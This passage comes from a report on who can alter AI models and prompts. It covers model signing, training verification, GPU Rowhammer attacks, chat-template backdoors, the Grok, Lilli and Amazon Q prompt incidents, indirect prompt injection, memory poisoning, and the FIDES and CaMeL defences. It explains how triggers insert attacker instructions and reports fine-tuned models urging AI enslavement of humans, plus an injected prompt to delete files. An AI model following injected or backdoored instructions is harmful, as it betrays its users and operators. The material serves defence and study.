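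Red Hat nevertheless lists protection against poisoning among the benefits of signing. Signing does protect against an attacker who replaces a good model with a poisoned one afterward, but not against one who poisoned the training data. CoSAI is more careful, saying that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. But the same paper claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", which does not follow, because a signature on a faulty model makes it easier to prove who released it.

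CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication. A signature made at publication would then cover the altered model. NVIDIA signs just before publishing. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and attesting the model again on release, so that an auditor can compare the two.

Signing protects users from a malicious hub altering a model only if they know from another source who should have signed it, so CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates this risk is too strong. NVIDIA, for example, tells users to download its public certificate from the same catalogue service that supplies the models. An attacker who controlled that service could supply a false model with a matching false certificate. A user who had obtained the certificate earlier, or through another channel, would notice.

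The design that Google's security team tried on Kaggle, which Google owns, depends even more on the hub. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how Kaggle confirms the uploader's identity and has the model signed during the upload, so the uploader does nothing extra. But an intruder who took over an uploader's account could obtain a genuine signature, and perhaps an intruder who took over Kaggle's identity system could too. The public log would record the signature in either case, but this helps only if the real owner reads the log.

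### Who signs and who checks in 2026?

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models, though IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. OpenSSF described the Kaggle scheme as a prototype in July 2025, but in the 2026 podcast Maruseac described it as working software in which Kaggle's upload library generates the signature and Kaggle's servers verify it. He listed wider adoption by hubs among the work still to do.

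Checking signatures is less common than signing models. NVIDIA and IBM both leave the check to the person who downloads the model, who has to install a tool and type a command. Maruseac hopes that PyTorch and similar frameworks, which most developers use to load models, will one day refuse to load a model whose signature fails the check.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes one way to enforce the check, using an add-on for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. The add-on verifies a model before the program that needs it starts, and blocks the program if verification fails. Its developers called it alpha software at launch. It acts only on programs that carry a particular label when they start, so an engineer who leaves off the label skips the check. A company that relies on the add-on therefore also needs a rule about who may start a program without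 the label.

### Did the July 2026 intrusion alter any hosted models?

In July 2026 Hugging Face detected an intrusion into part of its production systems. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, attributes the intrusion to OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that users host on the site). The company also verified that its published packages and container images were clean. The intruder gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. As of the disclosure, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data.

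Dubach reports in the blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that no unauthorised commit (a recorded change to stored files) or package was later found. He adds the fair caution that a company can find no altered package even though an intruder had the access needed to alter one.

Outsiders have to trust Hugging Face's account of what its records show. If a publisher signed a model before uploading it, a downloader can check that copy without relying on Hugging Face. For an unsigned model, the best substitute is to compare the hashes of the current files with those of a copy from before July, which should match.

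### Why training is harder to check

A signature can only verify a file that stays the same. The weights change at every step during training, so there is no stable reference hash to compare them with, as *AI Integrity* explains. If someone altered the weights between two steps, the result would look like any other intermediate state.

Developers regularly save checkpoints during training so that a job can resume after a crash. The training program can sign each checkpoint when saving it and verify the signature before resuming. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged another intern's job by altering a checkpoint. The job restarted from the altered file and produced a less accurate model. Checking the signature at the restart would have exposed the change, unless the interns could also sign as the training program.

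A provenance attestation is a signed statement of how the weights got from one checkpoint to the next, which signatures on the checkpoints don't show. In CoSAI's form, identity A attests that a model came from process P with inputs I. For the image-sharing site, the training server might attest that checkpoint 40 came from checkpoint 39, a particular version of the code and a particular batch of pictures.

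The statement may be false. CoSAI's remedy is for users to trust a signer less after discovering a false claim. This gives an established supplier a reason to be honest, but it does little to deter a spy who needs to deceive the company only once.

OMS currently allows only one claim per file, so a model that went through many stages could arrive with tens of extra files. Maruseac's group wants version 2 to combine them. An early proposal put each claim on its own line, but Maruseac pointed out that someone could delete a line. If they deleted a poor test result, the remaining claims would all still be true.

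### Replaying the training

The most thorough check is to repeat the training and see whether it gives the same weights. *AI Integrity* lists what a complete record of each step could contain, including the weights before and after, the training examples, the random seeds and the optimizer's state (running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight). For a model with 7 billion weights, the weights and optimizer state together need roughly 100 GB of storage, so saving them at each of 100,000 steps would take about 10 million GB.

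A company could instead save a full checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which needs about 10,000 GB, and keep only a hash for each step in between. An auditor would start from one checkpoint, rerun the next 1,000 steps with the recorded data and seeds, and compare hashes. This works only if the rerun is exact, so it can fail on a different kind of processor, because different kinds round numbers slightly differently.

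*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way for an auditor to reproduce a training run on a different type of processor. The trainer calculates at higher precision than the model needs, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded the close cases so that the auditor can round them the same way. The method reproduced training exactly across three types of NVIDIA processor, for models with 23 million and 117 million weights, far fewer than today's commercial language models have.

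To save money, an auditor might rerun only a sample of the training segments. If the auditor picks 5 of 100 segments at random, the chance of catching a trainer who cheated in half of them is about 97 per cent. If an intruder altered the weights in just one segment, the chance of catching it is 5 per cent. Sampling therefore works better for a client who suspects an outside firm of skipping work than for a company that fears a single act of sabotage.

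The trainer can also produce a cryptographic proof of each training step, which anyone can check without seeing the data. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) tested this on an image classifier with 10 million weights. Proving each step took about 15 minutes, but checking the proof took only 130 milliseconds. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

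### Hardware attestation

Some processors can report what software they are running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When a program starts in the chip's protected mode, the chip hashes the program and signs the hash, and a remote user compares it with the expected hash. The approved program can then hash the weights it loads or produces. This gives the user a statement of the weights' provenance that requires trusting the chip and its manufacturer rather than an employee.

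Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found that running a language model on a protected processor slowed most typical queries by less than 7 per cent, and that the slowdown was close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from moving data in and out of the processor. Training a large model moves a lot of data between many processors, so these figures may not apply to training.

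Attestation takes much less computation than proof and needs no second training run, but users have to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody extracts the key from a chip. The approved software also has to be checked by other means, because if the training code contains a backdoor, the attestation will still correctly show that the approved code ran.

### Changes after loading

The site may verify a model seconds before loading it, as CoSAI recommends, but the weights then stay in memory for as long as the service runs. Anyone who takes control of the server can change them there without altering the file on disk or its signature.

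An attacker may be able to change a model's weights without permission to write to them. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges arranged in rows, and the hardware refreshes the charges many times a second. If a program reads certain rows fast enough, charge leaks from a neighbouring row and some of its bits flip before the next refresh. In this attack, called Rowhammer, the attacker reads only his own memory, which the access rules allow, but changes bits in someone else's.

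In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most machine learning models. They flipped eight bits across four banks (sections of a memory chip) on an NVIDIA A6000. A single flip cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56 to 80 per cent.

Changing one bit can have a large effect because of how computers store fractions. In the 16-bit format that the researchers attacked, five bits hold an exponent, which sets the size of the number. Changing the highest of these bits from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.125 becomes 8,192 and overwhelms the weights around it.

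The attack's conditions are hard to meet. The attacker must run programs on the same GPU as the victim, which can happen when cloud customers take turns on one processor, and must place the victim's weights in a vulnerable part of memory. Lin and colleagues also assumed that error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits that let the hardware repair small errors. The researchers note that some cloud providers let customers disable it, and that on this type of GPU it can slow programs and take up memory.

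*GPUThor* (2026) compares three more attacks that followed. GDDRHammer produced 34 times as many flips by hammering the rows on both sides of the target. GPUBreach gave the attacker control of the whole system by altering the tables that determine which program may use which memory. The attacker could then presumably rewrite any number of weights. According to *GPUThor*, all four attacks caused only tens of flips per bank, and switching on ECC was enough to stop them. *GPUThor* introduces a less regular hammering pattern, intended to exploit GPUs that have ECC switched on.

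ECC is therefore still worth having, but it may no longer be enough. A company with valuable models can also avoid sharing GPUs with strangers, which removes the attacker's usual means of access. *AI Integrity* recommends periodically repeating the hash check on the model while it is in service, ideally through a channel that the hardware enforces. Serving software often converts weights to a shorter number format when it loads them. The hash from the signed manifest then won't match the bytes in memory, so the company would have to compute a second reference hash after the conversion.

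Simple tests would quickly reveal damage like that in the GPUHammer experiments, since a classifier that has lost most of its accuracy fails on nearly any set of pictures. A subtler change, such as a backdoor, is more worrying. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research that used bit flips to insert backdoors into models, although their own attack only reduced accuracy.

### What can a customer check from outside?

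A customer who uses a model over the internet sees only its answers and cannot hash the weights file. The provider could replace the weights with an altered version, or one that is cheaper to run, and keep the same name.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) propose a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same source. They tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers whose distribution differed from that of Meta's published weights.

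A model's outputs can differ from a trusted copy's without tampering, because a provider may have compressed the model or changed a setting. Matching outputs don't prove that the weights are the same, since a backdoor doesn't show in the outputs without its trigger. Customers also can't make this comparison when a model's maker keeps the weights secret, because they can't get a trusted copy.

### Fine-tuning as permission to write

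Owners agree to some changes to their models' weights. For example, several companies sell fine-tuning as a service, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to one task. The customer uploads examples and gets a private version of the model without handling the weights file directly. This gives the customer indirect write access, but only to that version and only through examples that the provider accepts.

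Those limits restrict how a model can be changed much more than they restrict what the change does to it. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a chosen set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

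A comparison in the same study shows how hard it is to judge training data by inspecting it. The researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The model trained on this version did not become hostile. A filter that examined only the code would have treated both datasets alike.

They also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained the DEPLOYMENT trigger, which Haselhorst and colleagues' method handled worst. This version's hostile answers also appeared almost only with that trigger.

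Turner, Soligo and colleagues got stronger effects in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Up to 40 per cent of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers reported that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

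These experiments show that testing a fine-tuned model only on its intended task is inadequate. A provider should also repeat the general safety tests that the original model passed, and record which base model and dataset produced the new version. The experiments used harmful training data and questions chosen to bring out the problem, so they don't suggest that fine-tuning a model on polite emails will make it hostile.

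The signed manifest should also include any adapter files. Fine-tuning often leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the changes in an adapter, a small extra file that the software applies when the model runs. Turner and colleagues produced broad misalignment with the smallest possible kind of adapter, applied to a single matrix of weights. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, such an adapter holds 10,000 numbers, while the full matrix holds 25 million. If the manifest lists only the base model's files, every hash will still match after someone adds or replaces an adapter.

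## Who can change the prompt?

Checks on weights and adapter files don't cover a language model's input, which usually includes more than the system prompt. Before each answer, the operator's software combines the standing instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools the model may use, and sometimes documents or saved notes. Some people can edit parts of this text directly, and others can add text to it without an account on the system.

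### Where companies keep their prompts

A system prompt is only text, so developers can keep it almost anywhere. The usual places differ in who can write to them and in how quickly a change reaches users. (A configuration service, in the table, is a program that supplies settings to other software while it runs.)

| Where the prompt is | Who can usually write to it | When a change takes effect | Common weakness |
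|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Developers who may approve changes; automated build accounts | At the next release | A build account has more permissions than it needs |
| Configuration service | Operations staff, often product managers too | Within minutes | Changes can skip code review |
| Database row | Administrators; the application's own account | At the next request | A flaw elsewhere in the application can expose the row |
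| Template inside a model file | Whoever packaged the file | When the software loads the model | Hardly anyone reads it |

Storing the prompt in a configuration service or a database lets staff change it quickly. If uploaders to the image-sharing site invent a new slang word for killing, the moderation team can add it to the prompt the same afternoon. But one person can make a harmful change just as quickly if the service doesn't require a second person to approve it.

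Many prompts combine text from several sources. For instance, a file in the repository may contain placeholders that the software fills from a database. A rule that protects only the file would miss the text from the database, so the requirement should cover the assembled prompt.

### Templates inside model files

A language model reads one sequence of tokens, so it needs markers to show where the operator's instructions end and the user's message begins. A chat template is a small program that inserts these markers every time the model runs. GGUF, a popular file format for compressed models, stores the template in the same file as the weights, so whoever packages the file can rewrite the template.

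Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed how to turn a template into a backdoor. The attacker downloads a model, adds fewer than ten lines to its template and uploads the altered file to a model hub. Let m be a conversation, T(m) the text that the original template produces from it, τ the trigger phrase and π the attacker's instruction. The new template T′ gives:

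- T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ;
- T′(m) = T(m) otherwise.

The model receives π as though the operator had written it. In one of the researchers' examples, a coding assistant adds password-stealing code whenever an ordinary phrase appears in the task.

The researchers tested 18 models. When the trigger was present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 to 15 per cent, and the models inserted the attacker's web links more than 80 per cent of the time. Without the trigger, they measured no loss of quality. Hugging Face's automated scans did not detect the altered files.

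A check that covered only the weights would miss this attack. A signature on the whole file would expose the change, but model makers usually publish uncompressed weights and leave others to produce the GGUF versions. The maker's signature doesn't cover those versions, and a repackager's signature shows only who repackaged the file.

Templates are readable, and there are few enough for people to review. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. After that review, a hub could warn users about any file whose template has not been approved.

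### Grok's prompt in February and May 2025

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new instruction in its system prompt, which xAI had left open to them: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the line, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed it after users complained, and Babuschkin said the system was working as it should.

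That is true only of detection. An employee had evidently been able to change the production prompt without anyone else reviewing the change before it reached customers.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This time the company had a review process for prompt changes, but Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that the process "was circumvented in this incident".

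xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, promised three remedies. The company would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. It would also have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Outsiders could confirm that Grok had given the strange answers, but they had to rely on xAI's account of the cause. The company didn't say who made the change, what the text was or how it got past review. One user got a Grok reply blaming a "rogue employee", and others got it to output a purported copy of the altered prompt. Neither is good evidence, because a chatbot has no special information about who edits its instructions and can make up a plausible prompt when asked for one.

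### What xAI said about July 2025

In early July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated code that Grok depended on, and the update restored a set of discarded instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. According to the company, these lines led Grok to copy the extremism in users' posts. xAI's engineers identified them by experimentally removing parts of the instructions. The update was live for 16 hours.

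xAI did not call this update unauthorised. If its account is accurate, an authorised engineer changed the prompt by changing the code that assembled it, perhaps without opening a prompt file. A rule that requires review only when somebody edits the prompt would not have applied.

xAI had also changed the published prompt deliberately that week. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports new instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views that Grok could substantiate. Outsiders could read those lines. But when the programmer Simon Willison looked for the line about offending people, he found that it was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, called xAI's practice of updating the public copy by hand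 inadequate. Perhaps staff had failed to publish a prompt that was in use, or perhaps the line came from a part of the code that the published files never included. Either way, people who had read every published prompt would not have seen it.

xAI does seem to have kept up some publication. On 15 July, Willison (2025) noted that the company had changed Grok 4's prompts to fix two further faults and shared the details on GitHub. xAI's GitHub page still offered the prompts in October 2025, and SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an entry in a directory of open-source projects, still listed the collection in May 2026. These listings establish that the collection was public, but they don't establish that its text matched what Grok was running on.

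Even a complete and current copy of the prompt would not show other ways of steering the chatbot. The Decoder reported that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump remained softer after xAI removed the February instruction, and suggested that the company might also be fine-tuning the model. A new model version or ordinary variation between answers could also explain some of this.

### McKinsey's Lilli

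On 9 March 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, announced that its AI agent had broken into Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI assistant. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* claims that the agent started with no password and within two hours could read and write the whole production database, which held Lilli's system prompts.

The agent used SQL injection, an attack on programs that build database commands out of text from users. A search request contains field names and values, such as the field "query" with the value "steel prices". According to CodeWall, Lilli's software handled the values safely but pasted the field names into its command unchanged. An attacker could write part of a command in place of a field name, and the database would carry it out. Error messages helped the agent work out the structure of the command over fifteen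 attempts.

CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten the prompts with a single command, which might have made Lilli give bad financial advice or slip confidential information into its answers. It doesn't claim to have changed any prompt itself. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) is four sentences long and doesn't mention prompts.

| Question | CodeWall's claim | McKinsey's statement | Public evidence |
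|---|---|---|---|
| Did Lilli have a vulnerability? | Yes, SQL injection and other flaws | Yes, fixed within hours; no details | No attack code or screenshots |
| What could an intruder read? | 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and more | No evidence that an unauthorised person accessed client data | Nothing to show how many records the agent retrieved |
| Could an intruder rewrite the prompts? | Yes | Not mentioned | No demonstration |
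| Did anyone rewrite them? | No claim | Not mentioned | None |

The first two answers can both be true, since an intruder may have been able to reach far more data than anyone opened. Edward Kiledjian makes this point in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a sceptical analysis that still finds the attack plausible. He also disputes CodeWall's claim that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Whether it does depends on how the owner has set up the database, which can be configured to record every change to a row.

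The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* notes that CodeWall had a commercial interest in the story. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the announcement before publication. That would make a serious falsehood less likely, but this claim also comes from CodeWall.

In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo argues that Lilli had ordinary software flaws and that nobody needed to trick the model. He is a co-founder of promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications. He thinks the flaws had unusually large consequences because someone who can write to the database that holds prompts can change the assistant's behaviour without releasing code. He recommends treating prompts as governed configuration instead of rows that the application can edit.

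This seems right, and it means an ordinary precaution would have helped. The vulnerable part of Lilli saved users' searches, so it needed permission to write to the table of searches but not to the prompts. If McKinsey had kept the prompts in a separate database and given the search feature no access to it, the same flaw would have exposed a great deal of data but would not have let anyone rewrite Lilli's instructions.

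### A malicious prompt in Amazon's coding tool

In July 2025 an intruder put a prompt into Amazon Q Developer's extension for the editor Visual Studio Code, and Amazon then distributed it. Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says that the intruder used an access token with wider permissions than it should have had. The intruder used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0.

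AWS (2025) explains in a companion bulletin how he got the token. Amazon's build service automatically ran code that strangers had proposed for the repository. That code could copy the service's memory, which contained the token. An outsider with permission only to suggest changes could therefore use the token to change the repository directly.

An intruder's addition to Amazon's AI coding agent included a prompt to delete files and cloud resources, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* (2025). The intruder added it on 13 July, Amazon published it on 17 July, and nobody reacted until 23 July. TechRadar reports nearly one million installations.

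The attack failed because of a mistake in the intruder's code. The first version of AWS's bulletin described only an attempted modification that had not affected users. Two days later, the company acknowledged distributing the code but said a syntax error had stopped it from executing. *CodeBreach*, a report by the security company Wiz, says the code did run on users' machines. The official vulnerability description, reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, fits both accounts. The added code started when a user opened the extension, but the error kept it from calling the Amazon Q command-line tool, so the AI never received the prompt.

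Amazon's release system built the file from the official repository, and a signature on it would have been valid. The failure came earlier, when a change entered the repository without a second person's approval.

### Text that nobody edits into the prompt

An attacker may not need write access to any of these places, because much of a model's input comes from elsewhere at run time. When a consultant asks Lilli a question, the software searches the firm's documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. If one of those passages contains an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It gives an attacker indirect write access to the prompt without any training.

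People who write tool descriptions can also change an AI agent's prompt. An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by sending email or running a search, and its prompt includes a short description of each tool. Whoever writes a description can put instructions to the model in it. If an outside supplier maintains the tool, the supplier can change the description after the company has approved it. The company can keep unreviewed changes out of the prompt by storing its own copy of the approved description and reviewing any new version as it would a new prompt.

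Some agents also save notes from one conversation and add them to the prompt in later ones. An attacker who gets a false note into this memory can influence the agent long after the original message is gone. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) cites research on poisoning agents' memories, including an attack that works through queries alone. A sensible precaution is to store each note's source with it. Otherwise the agent may later mistake a sentence from a stranger's web page for its own trusted record.

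*Silent Egress* (2026), which studies agents that leak data after reading web content, recommends keeping untrusted text in a separate part of the prompt and tracking which inputs contributed to each tool call. Designers of information-flow systems have worked out in detail how to do this.

### How FIDES keeps track of untrusted text

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES. Software outside the model labels every piece of data T for trusted or U for untrusted. The model's prompt also has a label, which stays at T only while everything in the prompt is trusted. A single untrusted email changes it to U, as in Biba's low-water-mark rule. Before the agent does anything consequential, such as sending money, an ordinary program checks the prompt's label and blocks the action if it is U. The model takes no part in this check,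 so an attacker can't get past it by persuading the model.

With these rules alone, an agent that had read one email could do very little afterwards. FIDES gets around this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. Suppose a user asks for a summary of her three latest emails and wants it sent to a colleague:

1. The software fetches the emails, stores their text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
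2. The planning model asks a second, quarantined model to summarise the variable. The quarantined model has no tools. FIDES stores its summary in another variable, labelled U.
3. The planning model tells the messaging tool to send the second variable to the colleague.

The planning model chose every step without reading the emails, so no email can redirect the message to someone else. An email can still spoil the summary, for instance if it contains an instruction for the quarantined model to return nothing. A stricter policy could also require the message itself to be trusted, but then the agent could not send this summary.

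Other tasks depend on what the emails contain. If the user wants a calendar entry whenever someone asks for a meeting, the planning model needs at least a yes or no on whether anyone has. The design lets the quarantined model return only that. An attacker can influence the answer but can't fit a new instruction into it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 malicious ones in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. None succeeded against FIDES with its policies on, although 21 did with the policies off. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that each agent completed without an attack.

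| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and policies, but no hidden variables | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On average, FIDES completed about half the tasks and the unprotected agent about 84 per cent. Some of the failures were by design, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. Others occurred because GPT-4o mixed up variable names. Replacing it with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41 to 68 per cent.

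The perfect security score depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would come from. A company doesn't know this about its own data. If it labels its shared calendar as trusted but outsiders can send invitations, FIDES will let their text through.

### CaMeL and the price of protection

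CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also separates a planning model from a quarantined one. The planning model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. As the program runs, CaMeL records where each value came from and, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), checks this origin at every tool call. For example, it might let the agent email a file to the file's owner but not to an address that came from a web page. The same paper argues that features of Python, such as its error handling, make it hard to prove that the tracking catches every flow of information.

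Researchers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest, but *AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL completed only 30 per cent of ordinary tasks, though no attacks succeeded. The underlying models and the strictness of the policies probably account for much of the difference. The designers of the original systems and later researchers working on rival defences all choose their own settings, so a company would have to measure the loss on its own tasks.

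The extra computing can also be substantial. In *AttriGuard* (2026), a task on Gemini 2.5 Flash took 165 seconds with CaMeL and 11 seconds without it, and CaMeL used more than ten times as many input tokens. The unprotected agent used some of its tokens carrying out the attackers' instructions, so the true overhead is probably higher. But *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapted both systems to agents that operate a computer, reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for the CaMeL version and 29.6 times for the FIDES version. CaMeL plans once, whereas the FIDES version resent the full history to the planning model at every step.

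*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested how much of the protection comes from the policies. With CaMeL's policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5. With them on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. In one case, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model never saw the file, but it wrote a program that would carry out any instructions in it, so separating the two models gave no protection.

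Labels cannot fully solve cases where a user asks an agent to act on untrusted data. If she tells it to pay the bill described in a document, an attacker who alters the document can change the amount or the recipient. Even if the system correctly labels the document as untrusted, the agent must refuse, ask her to confirm or take the risk. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independently built systems had trouble with the same few cases, and concluded that this is a limit of information-flow defences in general.

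People who see too many confirmation requests begin to approve them without reading them. *SPIDES* (2026), a system for agents that use a web browser, therefore measures how many tasks an agent can finish within a given number of approvals. The researchers tested the system with recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

Newer models are better at ignoring injected instructions, which somewhat weakens the case for these systems. *APPA* (2026) left AgentDojo out of its evaluation because frontier models resisted all its attacks without any defence. But in the tests it used instead, between 30 and 40 per cent of attacks succeeded with the protections turned off. A model that resists a published list of attacks may still fail against a new one, and an information-flow policy doesn't depend on recognising the attack. That protection seems worth a good deal of inconvenience for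 an agent that can move money, but much less for one that only recommends films.

FIDES would not have protected xAI or McKinsey from an edited system prompt. Costa and colleagues assume that system messages and tool descriptions are trusted, so anything an intruder writes into either gets the label T (trusted). Text added by a malicious chat template gets the same label. Companies need to control who can change the stored prompt before run-time labels can offer much protection.

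### Controls for the image-sharing site

The site can start by giving its moderation service's account read-only access to the prompt, since the service has to read the prompt for every upload but never has to change it. The prompt should also be in a different database from users' posts. Automated accounts should have limited permissions too. After the Amazon Q incident, AWS advised customers to revoke write permissions for their build service unless they were absolutely necessary, and not to run strangers' code automatically.

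The site's requirements already call for a second approver and a record of each prompt change, but xAI also had a review process in May 2025, and someone could bypass it. The release software should therefore refuse any prompt without a recorded approval from someone other than its author. If the site needs to make emergency changes at night, the software can let one person restore the previous approved version, but not write a new one.

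A signature lets the moderation service check that a prompt was approved. After the second approval, the release software signs the prompt together with its version number, and the service verifies both before using the prompt. An intruder who edits the database row can't produce a valid signature if the signing key is on another machine. As with model releases, the version number guards against the reuse of an old prompt that has a genuine signature. Old prompts can return after someone has replaced them. For example, someone had presumably once accepted the instructions that reappeared in Grok in July 2025.

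The site should also check the prompt after the software has assembled it. The extracted text will differ for each image, but the instructions around it should not, so the service can compute a hash of those instructions and compare it with the approved one. This would catch a change in the assembly code that alters the instructions without changing the prompt file. For a downloaded model, the check should also cover the chat template.

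Alerts should go to someone who cannot edit the prompt, and they should include the old and new wording because a message that only reports a change is easy to ignore. The site can also run a fixed set of test posts through the service every few minutes and alert staff when the answers shift. Even crude tests can catch a blatant change. A few questions about dogs and baseball would have revealed that something was wrong with Grok on 14 May. Such tests would probably miss an instruction that applied only to a single user or a rare phrase, so reviewers would have to find it by reading the prompt.

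Publishing a prompt lets people outside the company review it, as happened with Grok in February 2025. Willison recommended that xAI's public copy update automatically whenever the prompt in use changes. The image-sharing site has to keep its exact prompt from uploaders, but it could publish a hash of each version, computed from the prompt plus a long random string that stops outsiders from testing guesses. An auditor who later received the prompt and the string could confirm that they matched the published hash. She would also need trustworthy server records to confirm that the service had used that prompt.

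## Who can change training data that comes from outsiders?

Anyone who publishes a web page that a company later collects as training data has indirect write access to the model. Permissions on the dataset control who may alter the stored copy, but not what it contained when the company collected it. The company therefore can't list everyone who influences the model the way it can list everyone who has permission to edit its prompts.

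Language models take in most outside text during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text from a large general collection. Later stages, such as fine-tuning, are called post-training and use smaller datasets that companies mostly obtain privately. An outsider can poison pretraining data without breaking into anything, but can't be sure the poisoned data will pass the company's filters or end up in the training run.

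*AI Integrity* describes a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those repositories, and users could then get around the model's safety restrictions. The evidence is an account that Pliny co-wrote, and it is hard to tell from outside which text caused a model's behaviour.

### Buying a place in a dataset

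Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already get examples into the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that one way to do this is to exploit how maintainers distribute large image datasets. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of web addresses and captions, because storing the pictures themselves would be expensive and raise privacy and copyright problems. Each user downloads the pictures from the original websites, perhaps years after the maintainer compiled the list.

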